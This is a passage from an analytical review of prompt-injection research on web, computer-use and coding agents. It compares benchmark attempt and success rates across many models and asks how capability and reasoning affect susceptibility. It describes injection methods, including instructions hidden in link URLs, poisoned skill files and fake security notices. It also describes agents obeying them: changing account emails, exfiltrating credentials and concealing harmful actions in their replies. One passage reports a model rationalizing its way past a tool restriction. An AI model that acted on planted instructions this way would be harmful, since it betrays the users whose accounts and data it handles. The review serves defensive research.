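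To get around such forgetting, Evtimov and colleagues planted half of their attacks as links. The note claims that a function has moved, and the link's URL contains the attacker's instructions, so they stay visible on the next page. In one successful attack, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a Reddit post, but the agent clicked the link, landed on the account settings page, entered the attacker's email address and saved the change.

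The links worked badly against Claude for a different reason. A browser window may not show all of a long address, so an agent that relies on screenshots can follow the link without seeing what the attacker wants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began 34 of the 42 link attacks and finished none. Many of these may have failed because Claude didn't read the instructions rather than because it lacked the skill to carry them out.

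The plain-text attacks, in which the note on the page states the attacker's goal, are a fairer measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 3 of the 11 it began, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3 of 13, and o1 10 of 31. These completion rates, roughly a quarter to a third, are still low but higher than the combined rates.

Even the attempt rates may be too low, because agents could skip the note on some tasks. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* prevents this on GitLab. The user asks for one of two comments, depending on whether the issue mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read the issue to choose.

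Later papers differ in how they treat agents that start an attacker's task but don't finish it. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines separate rates for starting and finishing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) deliberately counts any diversion as a successful attack, as a precaution. This is reasonable for anyone planning ahead, since a more skilled agent might finish what today's agent only starts. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), however, cites the range of 16 to 86% simply as attack success rates, although attackers achieved their goals in at most 17% of cases.

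### Computer-use agents placed at the injection

Liao and colleagues tested agents that control a whole computer. The user asks the agent to look up instructions online, such as how to install a program, and follow them on the user's machine. The attacker has planted a message in the forum post, chat or shared document where the agent will look. In the main test of 864 cases, scripted actions take the agent straight to the planted text, and the agent then has ten steps to act.

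The table shows the average rates as percentages of all attack cases. The last column is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Operator is OpenAI's computer-use agent, which pauses for the user's approval when it detects a likely injection or is about to do something important. In one version of the test, the researchers simulated a user who approves everything.

| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate | Successes per attempt |
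|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general software | 92.5 | 66.2 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general software | 64.3 | 41.4 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general software | 59.0 | 39.3 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4 | 31.2 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4 | 42.9 | 0.67 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8 | 30.9 | 0.65 |
| Operator, checks respected | 14.1 | 7.6 | 0.54 |

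The results for the computer-use versions of Claude fit the argument. The newer model attempted fewer attacks than the older one but completed more, because it was much better at finishing them. With general software, the two models finished a similar share of the attacks they started, and the newer one attempted and completed slightly fewer.

GPT-4o finished the largest share of the attacks it attempted, but its completion rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal. When the goal was to damage files, which often takes a single command, it completed at least 95% of its attempts on every site. When the goal was to steal a file through the forum or shared documents, it attempted 88% and 73% of the attacks, respectively, but neither it nor any other agent completed one. Stealing a file that way means opening it, copying its contents and posting them somewhere, so the ten-step limit probably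 stopped some attacks that an agent could have finished with more steps.

### Computer-use agents that must find the injection

Liao and colleagues ran 50 of these cases from the beginning of the user's task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for 25, compared with all 50 when it had started at the injection.

Later versions of the paper add newer Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026, which they describe as the strongest computer-use agent to date. The outcomes were sorted by hand.

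| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Recognised an attack | Tried and failed | Stopped suddenly | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
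| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 total 47, not 50, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 cover 46 cases. Converting the counts into attack stages makes the models easier to compare. Reading and adopting are again combined in one column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is left out because its sudden stops could belong to more than one stage.

| Agent | Reach | Read and adopt | Complete | Attack succeeds |
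|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 50% to 83%. Better skills account for all of the rise, since the product of the rates of reaching the injection and completing its task went from 0.55 to 0.93, while the rate of reading and adopting it fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes in reaching injections or completing their tasks, but it recognised half of the injections as attacks and refused them, so the success rate dropped back to 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same score because it often failed to reach the injection or finish the task.

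### Does the gap between attempts and successes close?

If incompetence protects weak agents, stronger agents should finish more of the attacks they start. In the 50-case test, the share completed rose from 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80%, 97% and finally 100% for the Opus models. The tests by Zhan and colleagues show a similar rise for emailing stolen data. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 finished a far larger share of the attacks it began than GPT-4o did on BBC pages, but not on Booking.com.

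Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, finished a smaller share of the attacks it began than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, both on Cao and colleagues' Amazon pages and in Evtimov and colleagues' tests. The numbers are small in both cases. In Evtimov and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 3 of 45 attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 5 of 49.

A more basic problem with this measure is that an agent that becomes suspicious and returns to the user's task counts as having failed to finish. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, Claude-2 emailed the data in only 58% of the valid cases where it had retrieved it. Some of these failures may reflect caution rather than lack of skill, because Claude-2's replies often warned the user about strange content when attacks failed. If newer agents more often become suspicious and stop partway through, the gap between starting and finishing an attacker's task could persist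 even as their skill improves.

The hand-sorted outcomes are more convincing on this point, because the researchers separated agents that recognised an attack from agents that tried to do what the attacker asked and failed. Failed attempts fell from 7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How close are agents to the ceiling?

Skill can raise attack success only until reaching, reading and completing are near certain. Perfect navigation and execution could multiply an agent's attack success rate by at most

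maximum factor = 1 / (P(reach) × P(complete))

In the 50-case test, the factor is about 1.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.07 for Claude Opus 4.5 and exactly 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 must also have read every injection, because it either recognised the attack or carried it out in all 50 cases. Further gains in skill, including at reading the screen, therefore can't make it more susceptible to these attacks.

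The tests are small, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. Completing 25 of 25 attacks is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 11%. Reaching the injected text in 50 of 50 cases is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 6%. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 must be close to the maximum on these tasks, and its successors are unlikely to be worse at opening a forum post and running a command.

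The bigger limitation is that Liao and colleagues picked these 50 cases because attacks in them had already worked well against older agents, which selects for easy tasks. On harder attacks, such as stealing a file through the forum, the agents in the main test made many attempts and never succeeded. Running the newer models on those cases with a generous step limit would show whether they are near the ceiling there too. Until someone does, the old argument may still apply in full to long and complicated attacks.

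Attackers can also change what they ask for. A fixed benchmark includes only the goals its designers thought of, and once agents can complete all of them, the success rate no longer reflects improvements in skill. But an attacker who knows that agents have improved can ask for the hotel in Paris and the user's personal details as well as an airport shuttle. Two generations of agents could then have the same attack success rate on the benchmark, even though a successful attack on the newer one does far more damage.

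## Whether stronger models better distinguish user instructions from screen text

Once an agent reliably finds planted text and can carry out the instructions in it, its susceptibility depends on whether it treats them as orders. A stronger model might judge this better because it should better understand what the user wants. Comparisons between models support this idea only weakly, and they are hard to interpret because models from different companies differ in much besides capability.

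### What the agent has to judge

An agent has to follow some instructions that the user didn't write, such as a booking site's request to accept its terms. It therefore has to work out both who wrote an instruction and whether following it would serve what the user asked for.

A well-designed attack makes it hard for an agent to distinguish injected text from the user's instructions. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, every harmful action was related to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, an assistant was checking the user's inbox, where a planted email contained instructions to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, and doing so is harmful here only because the user would miss the deadline. An agent that only looks for out-of-place requests would therefore miss the attack.

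*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment directly, though with coding agents that work from text, not screens. The user has installed a "skill", a folder of instructions that teaches the agent a task such as making presentations. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to send a certain server a backup of every file it changes. The agent can't ignore everything that looks like an instruction, because the whole skill consists of instructions.

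Schmotz and colleagues ran the same cases with a policy approving the backups, with one forbidding them, and with no policy. An agent with perfect judgment would always make the backup when the policy approved it and never when the policy forbade it. The average results for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a much less clear split.

| Policy given to the agent | Planted instruction carried out |
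|---|---|
| Approves the action | 43.1% |
| None | 46.8% |
| Forbids the action | 26.1% |

The two policies changed the rate by only 17 percentage points, out of a possible 100. Agents were even slightly less likely to act with approval than with no policy. Perhaps any mention of security made some of them cautious, whatever the policy allowed. Some agents may also have failed to carry out approved instructions for other reasons, such as never reaching the relevant line.

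### Why capability might not be enough

A more capable model should be better at guessing what a user would object to. But developers also want capable agents to follow setup guides, respond to error messages and complete prerequisites without being told to, and an agent with these habits could be easier to fool with a fake prerequisite. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in GPT-5. Its benchmark tests agents that work through a command line. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as part of the user's task and carried them out too. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs that contained an attack, so a user who checked only the requested work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

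A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, made the same mistake when a user asked it to remove insecure cryptography from a project. The output of its first command included a fake security notice with instructions to verify the user's Amazon cloud credentials before changing any code. The model read the credentials, copied them into a project file, and then resumed the task. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a file of sample data that contained a request to enable remote access. It dismissed the request as social engineering, partly because it was unrelated to the documentation the user wanted.

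Models can also be better at distinguishing user instructions from screen text than their normal behaviour suggests. Nguyen and colleagues put the user's request in brackets, told five models to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated this instruction after every command. Attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because attacks had worked well on them. Adding an "untrusted" label to everything the agent read, with a reminder not to obey it, lowered the rate by 32.5 points. Neither change made the models more capable, so much of their original susceptibility must have come from their default behaviour.

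However, these instructions are less precise than real judgment. With the bracketed request, Gemma 3 12B's completion rate on users' tasks fell by 16.9 points, perhaps because the model also ignored instructions it needed.

### Thirteen models in a public competition

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes, is the largest comparison that includes agents working from screenshots. Dziemian and colleagues wrote 18 scenarios for agents that call software tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for computer-use agents. The main results leave out four pilot scenarios. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants wouldn't all attack the same one. The organisers asked companies to switch off their external filters, and turned off thinking for all models except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku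 4.5.

Across all settings, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other eleven models in between. The average in the computer-use scenarios was 3.1%, but Gemini's rate was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in the tool-calling scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. There were only eight computer-use scenarios, so it is hard to know whether screens themselves caused the difference.

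Dziemian and colleagues measured capability using scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation between these scores and attack success was r = −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. The p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about 30% of the time if there were no real relationship.

A confidence interval shows how little this rules out. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

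z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = −0.31 and n = 13, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. This comes from a Fisher-transformed z of about −0.32 with a standard error of about 0.32, which gives an interval for z from −0.94 to +0.30. The data are therefore consistent with stronger models being much safer (a correlation near −0.74) or somewhat easier to attack (near +0.29).

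A study with 13 models would usually miss even a fairly strong relationship. The true correlation would need to be about 0.7, positive or negative, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A correlation of −0.31 would be statistically significant with about 40 models. The interval, though wide, is probably still too narrow because it treats the 13 models as independent, when they come from nine developers, with three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon.

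GPQA is also a poor measure of how well an agent operates a computer. The published scores may come from models that were thinking before they answered, while most models in the competition were not. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for computer use, which is needed to answer this question. Few other studies can provide it. Of the eight earlier benchmarks in Dziemian and colleagues' comparison, only *WASP* and *OS-Harm*, a 2025 benchmark by Thomas Kuntz and colleagues, cover computer-use agents.

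Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. They say this agrees with the results of the Agent Red Teaming competition, which Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025. For example, they note that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kimi K2 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst.

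### Does the strongest Claude resist best?

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. In the Arena, attack success rates fell as capability rose across the three Claude models, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The more capable of the two Amazon Nova models also had the lower rate.

However, part of the Claude pattern comes from the second test in most scenarios, which was whether the agent's final reply hid the harmful action. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply hid it 23.7% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing each model's success rate by its percentage here gives a rough estimate of how often it took the harmful action.

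| Model | Attack succeeded | Reply hid the harmful action | Harmful action taken (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |

The estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded and nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two tests. Still, they suggest that attackers got Haiku to misbehave about 1.5 times as often as Opus, compared with 2.6 times in the headline rates. The rest of the gap arose because Opus was more likely to reveal what it had done. That is valuable to the user, but it doesn't undo an action such as buying the shuttle. Haiku also had thinking switched on while the other two models did not, which makes the three harder to compare.

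The models ranked differently in the coding tests by Schmotz and colleagues. They ran 82 attacks with plainly harmful instructions, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the passwords to the attacker. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 carried out 15.9%, and Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3%. Haiku carried out 7 attacks and Opus 13, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers gave attackers several attempts in varied settings, Opus was very slightly ahead of Haiku. But Sonnet was clearly the most susceptible, although it ranked in the middle of the Arena results.

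Haiku may have done well partly because it failed to notice or complete some attacks, a possibility we can't rule out because the published rates don't separate these stages. The two tests may also disagree because they used different types of attack. The Arena placed its text in emails, websites and code, where models can learn to distrust instructions, whereas skills exist to give the agent instructions. A model could learn to distrust a hotel advert without learning to question a presentation guide. In either case, the Arena ranking doesn't establish that more capable Claude models are more resistant.

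### Newer attacks on newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a second benchmark that builds on the Arena. Anthropic helped build the benchmark with Gray Swan (the company behind the competition), other AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and a US government counterpart. It has 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use. The organisers selected 1,130 of the participants' attacks, choosing ones that tended to work on several models. Anthropic ran them on its own and other companies' models, all with thinking switched on, and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries.

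| Model | Developer | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Results for the three GPT-5.6 models support the idea that capability helps. Sol, the most capable, was the hardest to attack, and attacks on it succeeded less than half as often as attacks on Luna. But susceptibility barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If capability alone lowered susceptibility, the new generation should have improved more. Perhaps OpenAI gives its leading model more robustness training than the other variants, and this training changed little between the two generations.

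Capability doesn't explain the large gap between the companies either. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both leading models, yet an attacker with 15 tries was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol. Every Claude model in the table also had a lower attack success rate than every OpenAI model. When rates are compared by ratio, on a logarithmic scale, the developer accounts for about 86% of the variation among the eight Claude and OpenAI models. That figure was calculated from the rates in the table and would change with a different set of models.

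Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result. It tested Claude without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would make competitors look better, so they can't explain Claude's lead. A bigger concern is how closely each company's training resembled the test. After the first competition, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its own models, to help make later models more robust. The new scenarios reduce this problem, but attackers may well have reused old tricks in them.

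The figures also suggest that a model may be good at rejecting some kinds of planted instruction and bad at rejecting others. A single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the actual rate was 20.0%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain scenarios. How a company's models rank on resistance can also change with the setting. In Anthropic's browser tests, Sonnet 5 resisted far better than Mythos 5, which is generally more capable.

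### Nineteen models at the command line

Nguyen and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Their agents work entirely through typed commands, so the results are not direct evidence about screenshots. The benchmark pairs 40 ordinary computing tasks with 56 attacks, planted in places such as files, settings and program output. The researchers collected 26,220 attacked runs with no defence in place.

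The researchers measured attacks in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the agent never finished the attack, so this measure is close to an attempt rate. Automatic checks tested for concrete results, such as stolen files or altered credentials, which is closer to an attack success rate. The table shows both measures for some of the models, along with the share of ordinary tasks each model completed when no attack was present.

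| Model | Ordinary jobs completed (%) | Planted text influenced the agent (%) | Concrete result found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5 | 22.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.0 | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.5 | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
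| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.0 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 |

Model size had opposite effects in different families. The larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to influence with planted text than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen2.5 model was easier. Results for newer releases were also mixed. Planted text influenced GPT-5.4 half as often as GPT-5, although both completed the same share of ordinary tasks, so something other than skill at those tasks must have changed. Google's newer Flash-Lite model was much more capable than the older one, but planted text influenced it more than twice as often.

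The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is less certain than the judge's figures suggest, because automatic checks of concrete results showed a fall only from 25.8% to 19.6%. In a sample that humans also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had gone along with the attack. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases in that sample, so the judge's usual error rate should be lower. The automatic checks also make mistakes, for example by counting a suspicious action that the agent would have taken anyway.

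Nguyen and colleagues measured overall capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its correlation with the judge's attack rate was −0.28, close to the Arena's −0.31. If the −0.28 covers the 16 models in their plot, which leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.25. Two studies with similar weak correlations are slightly more convincing than one, but both are weakened by comparing models from companies that train them differently.

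Success at ordinary tasks is a more relevant measure of an agent's capability than a knowledge test. Calculations using the 18 models with published results give a correlation of about 0.03 between task success and how often planted text influenced the agent. The correlation between task success and how often the attack produced a concrete result is about 0.53 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.80). This pattern is what one would expect if capable agents are fooled about as often as weak ones but finish more of what the attacker asks. Planted text influenced GPT-3.5 in 16.8% of runs, but the attack produced a concrete result in only 7.5%. For GPT-5, the two rates were nearly equal.

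Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the second correlation drops to 0.44 and its interval includes zero. Agents that do more work might also set off more false alarms in the automatic checks.

### Why longer runs may not be the cause

Nguyen and colleagues also found that models that take more steps on ordinary jobs tend to be easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Longer runs may increase the risk by exposing the agent to more planted text, but models that take more steps also differ in size, training and persistence, any of which could affect how they treat instructions.

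To remove such differences, the researchers compared runs by the same model. They subtracted each model's average from its own results before calculating the correlation:

r(within) = correlation of (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) and (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the length of run i by model j, yᵢⱼ indicates whether the attack influenced it, and x̄ⱼ and ȳⱼ are that model's averages. Across 21,532 runs, the correlation was about 0.00, so an agent's longer runs were not compromised more often than its shorter ones. This is evidence against the idea that each extra step exposes an agent to more danger.

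Longer runs may still be more vulnerable. Jobs that need many steps may happen to contain less convincing attacks, which could hide the effect of length. A successful attack can also change the length of a run, for example by adding the attacker's tasks or making the agent give up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but many of its runs stopped at a cost limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as robustness. A better test would give the same agent the same job and vary only whether the attack appears early or late.

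The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding programs, only 22% worked again. Some would have failed on a second try even in the original software, because the researchers had picked only past successes. But the ranking of the models also changed, so a ranking from one agent program may not hold in another.

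### How much is due to the developer?

Capability and robustness could be correlated across companies even if capability had no effect on robustness. Suppose one company spends a large budget on both building stronger models and training them against injections, while a poorer company does neither. The richer company's models will seem safer because they are stronger, when they are actually safer because of the extra training. Capability can instead seem to reduce robustness if a company with very capable models neglects this training, as may be the case with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena.

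Comparing models from the same company only partly isolates the effect of capability, because companies don't train all their models alike. Sol and Luna might differ in robustness training as well as capability, as might Opus and Haiku. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to change the training of a single model and keep everything else the same.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They tested two Llama models with and without SecAlign, a method that trains a model not to follow instructions in the part of its input marked as data. Both versions of each model faced the same 400 combinations of job and attack, again at the command line.

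| Model | Without SecAlign | With SecAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

SecAlign affected the attack rate much more than model size did. It cut the rate by a factor of 2.2 for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Without SecAlign, the larger model was about 1.15 times as susceptible as the smaller one. With SecAlign, the smaller model was about 1.5 times as susceptible as the larger. Both differences between the sizes are small enough to be due to chance.

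The reversal is consistent with capability helping mainly when a model has been trained to use it against injections. A large model may be able to work out what the user wanted but still follow planted instructions until it is trained not to. Two models are far too few to establish this, and they come from slightly different versions of Llama. SecAlign also teaches a simpler rule than the full judgment a booking agent needs, and participants in the Arena found many attacks that worked on a 70-billion-parameter model trained with it.

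The differences between developers and training methods are therefore large enough on their own to produce the weak correlations in the Arena and in the command-line tests. They could also hide a real effect of capability in either direction. To test for such an effect, a developer could give several sizes of one model the same robustness training and test them on the same screenshots, recording separately how often each read the planted text, acted on it and finished the attack.

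## How reasoning before acting changes susceptibility

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they act, which AI companies call thinking. Developers can usually turn thinking on or off, or set how much effort the model puts into it. This makes its effect easier to study than that of capability in general, because researchers can test the same weights with and without thinking and so avoid the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between models.

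Comparing a model with thinking on and off doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because companies also choose how to train each mode. If a company did most of its robustness training with thinking on, the model might resist injections better in that mode because of the extra training rather than because reasoning helps it detect them. Thinking can also make an agent better at carrying out tasks, including the attacker's.

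### How thinking could help or hurt

Suppose the booking agent sees the shuttle note in the sidebar. If it reasons before acting, it can first write that the user asked only for a room, that the note is in an advertising space, and that booking sites don't normally require a shuttle. These inferences are easy, but a model may not make them if it has to choose an action immediately after seeing the screenshot.

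The agent could also reason that a guest arriving on Friday night will need transport, that the shuttle is cheap, and that the site seems to require adding it to the basket first. Longer reasoning gives the agent more chances both to notice a problem and to explain it away.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model explaining away a rule, though no injection was involved. A near-final version of the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. In its reasoning, it called the rule "unambiguous", then argued that a literal reading would be absurd, and fetched the page with a command anyway. Anthropic saw the model try to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. But an attacker can put a plausible excuse in the planted text, so the model doesn't have to invent one.

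An agent might also mistake planted text for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by the style of the text, so an agent might treat a note written like its private reasoning as a conclusion it had already reached.

### Longer reasoning in text experiments

The main early evidence that reasoning makes models less susceptible comes from an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how much computation two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning before they answered. In a browsing test, a model received a difficult factual question and the text of a web page containing the answer. The researchers had added instructions to the page telling the model to output "COMPROMISED". The attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned more,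 and in most settings the success rate fell to zero. The same happened when the model received a series of web results with the attack in the last one.

The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so the improvement came from reasoning alone. But the attack was crude, since printing an unrelated word obviously doesn't answer the question. Zaremba and colleagues found that reasoning helped much less on ambiguous tasks. When an attacker program could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. A request to add a shuttle to a hotel booking is more ambiguous than the first attack but less ambiguous than the second.

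Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely to an attack. It must separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell data from instructions. There must be rules about what to do, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to the case in front of it. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last condition. A screenshot-based agent may fail the first, because pixels don't record who wrote the text on the screen. An agent booking a hotel could reason perfectly about a rule against obeying advertisers and still add a shuttle because it thinks the hotel wrote the advertiser's note.

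More reasoning didn't always reduce attack success, even on the clearest tasks. In one arithmetic test, the attacker filled part of the input with examples meant to make the model give seven times the correct answer. The attack failed when the model did very little reasoning. As the model reasoned more, the attack's success rate rose and then fell towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe the model with very little reasoning didn't have enough computation to follow the attacker's pattern. Weak agents get the same accidental protection when they can't finish an attack.

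In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit and adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to stop early. In their injection test, each model received a main instruction and data containing an unrelated second instruction. QwQ-32B ignored the second instruction about 35% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 75% of the time with a limit of 16,000.

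Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. Models allowed to reason more were more likely to recall and apply this rule. An agent with neither such a rule nor equivalent training might gain much less from reasoning.

They also object that earlier work assumed attackers couldn't see or exploit the reasoning itself. When they checked the reasoning for malicious content instead of checking the final answer, longer reasoning looked worse. The score of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something to go wrong. If each token has at least a probability p of being malicious, then over L tokens

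P(at least one malicious token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented p of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

This measure is too strict for most injections. A model that copies out a planted instruction in order to reject it could count as a failure, even though no harm follows. Wu and colleagues accept that malicious text in the reasoning is not always a practical risk, but they warn about models that use tools while reasoning. A computer-use agent is similar because it alternates between reasoning and clicking. If it decides early that the shuttle is necessary, it may buy one before reconsidering.

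### Coding tests and screen tests

Anthropic tested the same Claude models with thinking on and off in coding and computer-use environments. The attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table combines results from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and shows the percentage of all attempts that succeeded without safeguards in place.

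| Model | Coding, thinking on | Coding, thinking off | Computer use, thinking on | Computer use, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71 | 45.26 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34 | 10.43 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 17.44 | 7.14 | 6.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 2.25 | 6.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

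In coding, thinking cut the attack success rate by a factor of 2.5 for Opus 4.8, 3.6 for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 for Opus 4.7, the three models that were still fairly easy to attack. Attacks on the other three rarely succeeded with or without thinking, so there was little room for improvement.

The computer-use results show no such pattern. Thinking slightly lowered the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6 and slightly raised it for Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, the difference was one to four attacks out of 2,800. The exception was Sonnet 5, whose attack success rate was 2.7 times lower with thinking on.

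Even the larger differences are uncertain, because we learn much less from 200 attempts at one scenario than from attempts at 200 scenarios. All of the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 came from a single scenario. If an agent happens to reason badly about one scenario, that scenario alone can raise the attack success rate by as much as 7 percentage points.

Thinking looks more useful on screens when the modes are compared by the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. With thinking, that number fell from 9 to 7 for Opus 4.8, from 9 to 6 for Sonnet 4.6, from 7 to 4 for Sonnet 5, and from 3 to 1 for Opus 4.7. It stayed the same for Opus 5 and rose from 2 to 3 for Mythos Preview.

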